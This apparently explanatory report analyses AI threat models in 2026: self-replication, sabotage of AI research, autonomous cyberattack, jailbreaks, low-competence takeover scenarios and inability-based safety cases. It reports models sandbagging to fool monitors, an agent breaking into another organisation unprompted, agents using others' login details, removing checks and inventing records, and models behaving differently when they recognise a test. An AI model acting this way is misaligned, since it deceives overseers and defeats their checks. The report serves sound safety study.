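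UK AISI designed the benchmark to provide evidence only that a model can't replicate on its own. A model that fails some of the components probably can't, but one that passes them all might still fail at the whole sequence. The benchmark is therefore most informative while models do badly on it, and becomes less reassuring as scores rise.

These results are also more than a year old, and agents have since become far better at hacking. An agent that can break into servers may not need to rent them, but keeping a large model running unnoticed on somebody else's server is much harder than running code there for a few days. A leading model needs expensive specialised chips, and their use shows up in electricity consumption and bills.

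How hard it is to get the weights depends on the model. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to theirs, so an agent would have to deceive somebody or find a way around the rule. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so if agents became good at the later stages, the first model to replicate might be an open one several months behind the best.

As of late 2025, AISI had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate itself. This is only weakly reassuring, because the models mostly lacked the ability to do so. If they acquire it, even a very rare attempt would matter, because a company can't recall a copy running on computers it doesn't control.

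### Sabotage of AI research

AI companies increasingly use agents to build the next generation of models. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, call this "handoff". They fear a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent passes its misalignment to a more capable successor, which then does the same. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists training data, training code and evaluations among the things a rogue model could corrupt.

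Spoiling research requires much less skill than steering it. An agent that wants a safety experiment to fail can do poor work, which will look like the mistakes that honest agents make. To give the next model a particular goal, the agent would have to know how changes in training affect what a model pursues. Pistillo and colleagues say that developers themselves have no reliable method for this. A misaligned agent would face the same problem, which makes a deliberate misalignment cycle less likely than their diagram suggests.

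But misalignment could also spread without any plan. Suppose an agent has learned to satisfy graders instead of solving problems, and a company asks it to write the grading programs for the next model. It may write graders that are easy to fool, and the next model will then learn the same habit, even though neither model knows anything about shaping a successor's goals.

UK AISI found that models told to underperform on a test can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors, and that this becomes easier as tasks get more complex. In more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests, which covered models released up to October 2025, it found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more recent OpenAI incident report, *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*, which suggests that models have since underperformed without being told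 to.

The opportunity for sabotage is growing quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

People review very little of this work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read at most about one in a million.

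That figure doesn't show how much sabotage gets through, because fifty well-chosen transcripts might include more of the serious cases than a million chosen at random. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much gets through by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. AI companies have begun to let outsiders test their monitors this way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers.

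Review also has to be fast enough. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started looking at the case three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If 5,000 flags arrived at once and people went on reading 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to read them all. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up review in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough.

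People still set the direction of research and approve major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Both tasks require the strategic judgement that METR found agents lack. But a company under competitive pressure might let agents make these decisions before they have that judgement, because each decision people hand over speeds up the work. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Sabotage through such decisions would be hard to recognise, because the effects of a bad research direction may take months to show and can look like bad luck.

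### Autonomous cyberattack

Of the four threats, autonomous cyberattack requires the fewest capabilities that agents still lack. Agents are good at finding security flaws, partly because a computer can immediately check whether an exploit works. In AISI's tests, they have completed a simulated attack of 32 steps. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to another organisation's systems, although nobody had told them to attack it.

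According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 144*, Anthropic believes that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 to attack about thirty targets around the world. The AI did 80–90% of the work, including writing exploits and extracting data, and people made four to six critical decisions. This was misuse, because people supplied the intent, but the split between technical work by the agent and judgement by people fits what METR found in its tests.

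If people do only 10–20% of the work of an attack, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks. If agents did all the work, the number of attacks would no longer depend on the size of the team. Automating the last 10–20% may therefore matter more than automating the rest did.

No one has yet shown whether agents can beat defenders who respond. Nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks, and the company that the July agents attacked didn't know at first that they were there. A security team that notices an intruder can cut off access, change passwords and watch for a second attempt, and the attacker then has to guess what the team knows. In METR's assessment, agents were worst at this kind of reasoning. If a new model became good at it, companies would lose some of the protection they get from detecting an attack early.

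### When a person supplies the intent

Misuse needs to be treated separately because a person who uses an agent to cause harm can also supply whatever skill the agent lacks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, human attackers made up for the agent's weak judgement. An inability that makes an agent safe on its own may offer little protection when a capable criminal directs it.

The main obstacle to misuse is often a safeguard rather than a missing skill. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request that get past these defences. In every system it has tested, UK AISI has found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request.

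The defences can improve, though. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a system released six months later. Across the models AISI compared, the strength of the defences depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks.

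Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block such use.

In biology, the usual worry is that a model could give a novice the skills of a trained scientist. AISI reports that models beat experts with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions and by up to 90% at giving advice on failed experiments. The odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used a model as for those who used only the internet. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% for the group that used a model.

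A trial in a real laboratory gave a very different result. In a February 2026 study, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people.

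The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help. There were so few successes that the result is compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to nearly a threefold rise, which would matter if many people tried.

The gap between the written tests and the laboratory may come from manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but not supply. It may also arise because novices have to notice that something has gone wrong and explain it before a model can advise them. More capable models would probably help more with the second problem than with the first. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help. A real attack would also require many steps beyond the tasks in the trial, and could fail at any of them.

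### How much competence a catastrophe needs

Many researchers think an AI takeover would require very high competence, sustained for a long time. Wiblin gives the reasons in an account of METR's findings. To spread between computers and avoid shutdown for weeks, a rogue agent would have to keep its login details working, communicate with its copies and avoid leaving suspicious traces in several kinds of record. A serious mistake in any of these tasks could expose the whole operation, and if investigators got involved, all those records would have to be consistent with each other.

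*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum essay, challenges the assumption that somebody competent would be investigating. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay notes that most takeover stories pit a very intelligent AI against a reasonably competent civilisation, so the AI has to be brilliant to defeat alert defenders. It considers instead whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that responds badly to new technology.

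Its examples of carelessness are real incidents. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text that reviewers had rated lowest. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, an internal agent posted advice without approval, and an employee followed it, causing a security incident that let staff see sensitive data they were not authorized to view.

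The writer extrapolates from these to more serious failures. A government might order a company to turn off its safety measures because they slow down deployment. Companies might reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%. People might help a visibly misaligned AI because they agree with its goals or expect to profit. In such a world, the AI would not need to be very good at secrecy, because the people who noticed the danger would lack the power to stop it.

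Careless defenders can help an attacker as much as a large gain in skill would. The 50-step plan in the earlier example worked about 8% of the time. If careless defenders make 30 of the steps unnecessary, it works about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To do equally well against careful defenders, the agent would have to cut its error rate per step from 5% to about 2%.

This changes what "competence" means in the claim that danger depends mainly on it. An attempt's chance of success depends on how skilled the agent is compared with the people who might stop it. Danger can rise because agents improve, defenders get worse, or the defenders' task becomes harder while their skill stays the same. METR made the same comparison when it concluded that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust against a company that gave the problem high priority.

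The essay is less convincing about how bad the outcome would be. Its incidents show that organisations make foolish mistakes in ordinary times, but people often become more careful once a threat is obvious. One commenter hopes for a near miss that does severe damage and makes people more careful. The writer shares this hope and thinks that most futures in which humanity survives include something like it.

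Another commenter argues that incompetence would limit the AI as well. Without very powerful AI, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely. A smaller disaster might leave many survivors but wreck the chip factories and research laboratories that further AI progress depends on. The commenter imagines an internet so full of scams, viruses and faulty code that hardly anyone can still develop AI. On this view, low-competence scenarios are a good reason to expect severe damage but a weaker reason to expect extinction.

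This reflects a disagreement about institutions. The commenter who hopes for a near miss suggests that pessimists may agree with optimists that people *could* make AI safe, but doubt that the people and organisations involved will be competent enough. Measuring agents' skill can't settle that question. Events in 2026 give both sides some support, since OpenAI overlooked early warnings before the July break-in, while Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it within days.

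### Threats that do not wait for more skill

Accidents can add up to serious harm even if agents gain no new abilities. Suppose agents at one company do 50 million pieces of work a week, about the lower estimate for Anthropic's main internal platform. If one in a million causes $10,000 of damage, an invented figure, the agents cause 50 such accidents a week and $26 million of damage a year. No single accident would justify an emergency response, and the losses might fall on people who never learn that an agent caused them.

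Accidents seem unlikely to add up to a catastrophe, because people can repair most of the damage and usually change a system that keeps costing them money. The danger is greater when accidents weaken something everyone relies on, such as widely used software, because the faults can build up for years before anyone discovers them.

Over-dependence is a different problem, because it can grow while the agents work well. A company or society depends too much on agents when it can't stop using them even if it has good reason to. Anthropic has already warned, as Pistillo and colleagues note, that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Staff who no longer understand the code will find it harder to take over the work if the agents fail.

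*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes an extreme scenario from the researcher Andrew Critch. Companies compete to automate, and each new system is acceptable on its own. Without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone, the systems together form an economy that is too fast and opaque for governments to follow, and its effective goals drift away from what people need to survive.

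Critch's scenario requires agents that can run most of an economy, which agents cannot yet do. Milder dependence can develop without that skill, because a company can come to rely on agents that are merely cheap and adequate. Each year it relies on them, fewer of its employees know how to do the work.

Depending on agents also makes it harder to respond to every other threat. OpenAI could pause access to its long-running model because only a limited group was using it. Anthropic would find it much harder to pause the agents that write more than 90% of its new code, even with evidence that something was wrong with them.

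## Safety cases and thresholds built on inability

Companies have released many AI models on the assumption that the models weren't skilled enough to be dangerous. In the early 2025 Transformer article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, METR's Lawrence Chan says AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models were safe. On this reasoning, a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon.

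Companies rarely spelled this reasoning out. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote it down step by step, partly so people could see where it might fail.

### From a danger to a test score

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways use them. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the skills to increase the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. The developer divides that broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them.

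The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains how to make such an argument. The developer lists the dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It then concentrates on those that are easiest to carry out, because a model that can't manage them very probably can't manage harder ones. For each danger, it chooses test tasks that require the same skills, and justifies the choice with expert advice or experiments. It then runs the tests and compares the scores with a limit.

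In an invented example, a company wants to show that its agent could not help an amateur break into a water supplier's computers.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An amateur uses the agent to attack the water supplier | The company overlooks a likelier danger, such as a skilled criminal who uses the agent to attack more targets |
| Ability required | Finding and exploiting a flaw in unfamiliar software | The attacker uses a route that needs no such ability, such as a stolen password |
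| Practice tasks | 40 break-ins that experts consider easier than the real attack | The tasks are easier for people but harder for agents |
| Score | The agent solves 3 of the 40 | The testers used poor tools or too small a budget, or the agent underperformed on purpose |
| Limit | The company treats 8 or more as dangerous | An agent could already be dangerous at a lower score |

The choice of practice tasks matters most. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 18%, and an agent whose real attacks succeeded that often would not be harmless. The argument therefore needs practice tasks so much easier than the real attack that an agent failing most of them would have almost no chance of carrying out the attack. Experts judge how much easier the tasks are largely by what people find difficult, which is a poor guide for agents that write excellent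 software but struggle to operate a website.

The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as scores approach the limit. One reason is that an agent can score below the limit by chance. An agent whose true success rate was exactly at the limit of 20% would solve three or fewer tasks in only about 3% of such tests, but seven or fewer in about 44%. A score of seven would also leave no room for mistakes in choosing the tasks or setting the limit.

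The template doesn't specify where the limits should be. A full safety case would also need other kinds of evidence, such as proof that the developer's staff have the right training.

### Competence as the trigger

Companies' safety rules turn such limits into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold, CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons, and another for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

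Developers have good reasons to make competence the trigger. In the formula for deliberate harm, an inability argument can assume that every run is an attempt. If the chance of success is close to zero, the developer doesn't need to measure the agent's propensity, which varies a great deal with the situation, or worry about whether a user lies about what the agent is for. Tests of skill also tend to have clear results, since an agent either breaks into the practice software or doesn't, and developers can run them before anyone outside the company uses the model.

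But a threshold based only on ability leaves out most of the other factors. Two models with the same skill get the same safeguards even if one attempts harm several times as often. The threshold also wouldn't reflect an improvement from a better harness and instructions, such as the one OpenAI found after the July break-in. Nor does it account for the permissions customers keep adding after the developer has tested an agent. It doesn't cover accidents either, because an agent far below every threshold can still delete a database.

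Testing an agent before release also carries risk, because the developer has to build a test environment strong enough to contain the agent before knowing how skilled it is. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test.

### What a low score leaves open

An honestly earned high score proves that an agent has an ability, but a low score proves only that it failed with the prompts, tools and budget its testers gave it. Someone may later get more out of the same model with a better harness or a larger token budget. Developers can allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, but sudden rises in ability make it hard to know how large that margin should be.

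Tests also become useless as evidence of inability as models improve. Lab-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology knowledge, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on finding errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. With a score like that, the developer can no longer cite poor performance on the test to argue that the model is safe. The score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, however, since making a weapon takes much more than correcting written instructions.

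A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 risk report that a model could do this on a person's instructions or of its own accord, for example to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «κλέβει» στα τεστ*, a second-hand account of work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a model that deliberately answered several chemistry questions wrong to look less capable.

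One such case in an artificial experiment is weak evidence of how common sandbagging is. But sandbagging is a particular problem for inability arguments because they depend on low scores, and a capable model can score low on purpose. A misleadingly high score is harder to get, since a weak model would have to get lucky or cheat.

### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is easier for a model that knows when it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also replays real user conversations while a second model simulates the agent's tool responses, but mistakes in the simulation can reveal that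 the situation isn't real.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research that trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But both models still had rare, serious failures, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that they often speculated that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

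OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that test recognition can also make models look less safe than they are, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their study, published in November 2026, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

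The gap seems to depend on what a model thinks is being tested. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

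If a model's recognising that it is being tested can distort results in either direction, a developer can't assume that its real behaviour is somewhat worse than its score. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But a safety case requires more than a ranking, because the best-behaved of six models may still be too dangerous to release. Although the study measured behaviour rather than skill, a model that misunderstands the purpose of a skill test could also score too low without trying to hide anything.

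OpenAI now also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's login details, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI wants these searches to become a core part of its safety cases. But the searches have the same weakness as a test of skill, because an unsuccessful search doesn't prove there was nothing to find.

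### How Shlegeris's prediction turned out

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Chan expected developers to switch from arguing that a model can't do dangerous things to arguing that it can't do them while people are watching it closely. He thought they were "not at all" ready for this.

For biological weapons of known kinds, the switch began within months. Anthropic first released models with filters against such misuse in May 2025. In a public reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the company has very strong biological safeguards because trials of how much its models help people with biology had worrying results. He adds that the filters block enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them.

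In hacking, the prediction was off by a few weeks at most. OpenAI first treated a model as High, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and in September it named Astra its first Critical model. An inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer rule out the ability, which may happen well before anyone shows that the model has it.

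The argument has lasted longer for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Shlegeris was therefore right about some of the main dangers but not all of them.

When a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of serious harm, its safety case has to rely on safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better protection against their use for hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting.

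Unlike a lack of skill, a safeguard can be left off by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than one might guess from the number of chats. But the missing filters would not have mattered if the models had been unable to help with bioweapons.

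Developers can test safeguards with control evaluations. Shlegeris compares these to security at a bank, which assumes that a few of its tellers are dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. The testers assume that the agent is hostile, look for strategies that would get it past the safeguards, and check whether the agent can carry them out. Developers still need an inability argument, but a narrower one, because the agent may be able to do harm as long as it can't defeat the people and programs guarding it. METR used much the same reasoning in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

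### What Anthropic still argues from inability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines inability with arguments about propensity and safeguards. Its assessment of misalignment begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm without being noticed. On propensity, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped its tests. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

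Several arguments are safer than one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the arguments from inability, good behaviour and safeguards each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But a model that recognises tests could hide both its skills and its bad behaviour. If half of the failures of the first two arguments happen together for this reason, the chance that all three are wrong rises to about one in 190. The limitations Anthropic lists for its assessment include unrecognised test awareness, covert capabilities that are stronger than it believes, and sudden changes as models get larger.

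Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed that part of the report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, so they could check its reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

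METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. For the August report, METR had extensive access to non-public data. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

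That threshold no longer depends on a test of skill. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models. Under the current rule, described in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. A model can't easily hide its ability from this measure, because the company would see its research go faster. But the company can't observe a speedup until it happens, so the threshold gives advance warning only if the company's expectations are accurate.

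In August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Toby Ord thinks the true figure could be about 1.4, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the test scores Ord reinterprets.

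Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in a later filing for its stock market listing that it has now met the threshold.

A threshold makes people safer only if the company acts when it crosses it. Anthropic had planned to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by this point. According to Rodriguez, it has said only that it is evaluating the implications. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Amodei was answering, objects that Anthropic's current policy drops its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

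Outsiders also find it harder to check the arguments that replace claims of inability. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a test of its skill, but only people inside the company can examine the company's monitoring or unreleased models. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose which redactions mattered.

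Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but who gets access still depends on company policy.
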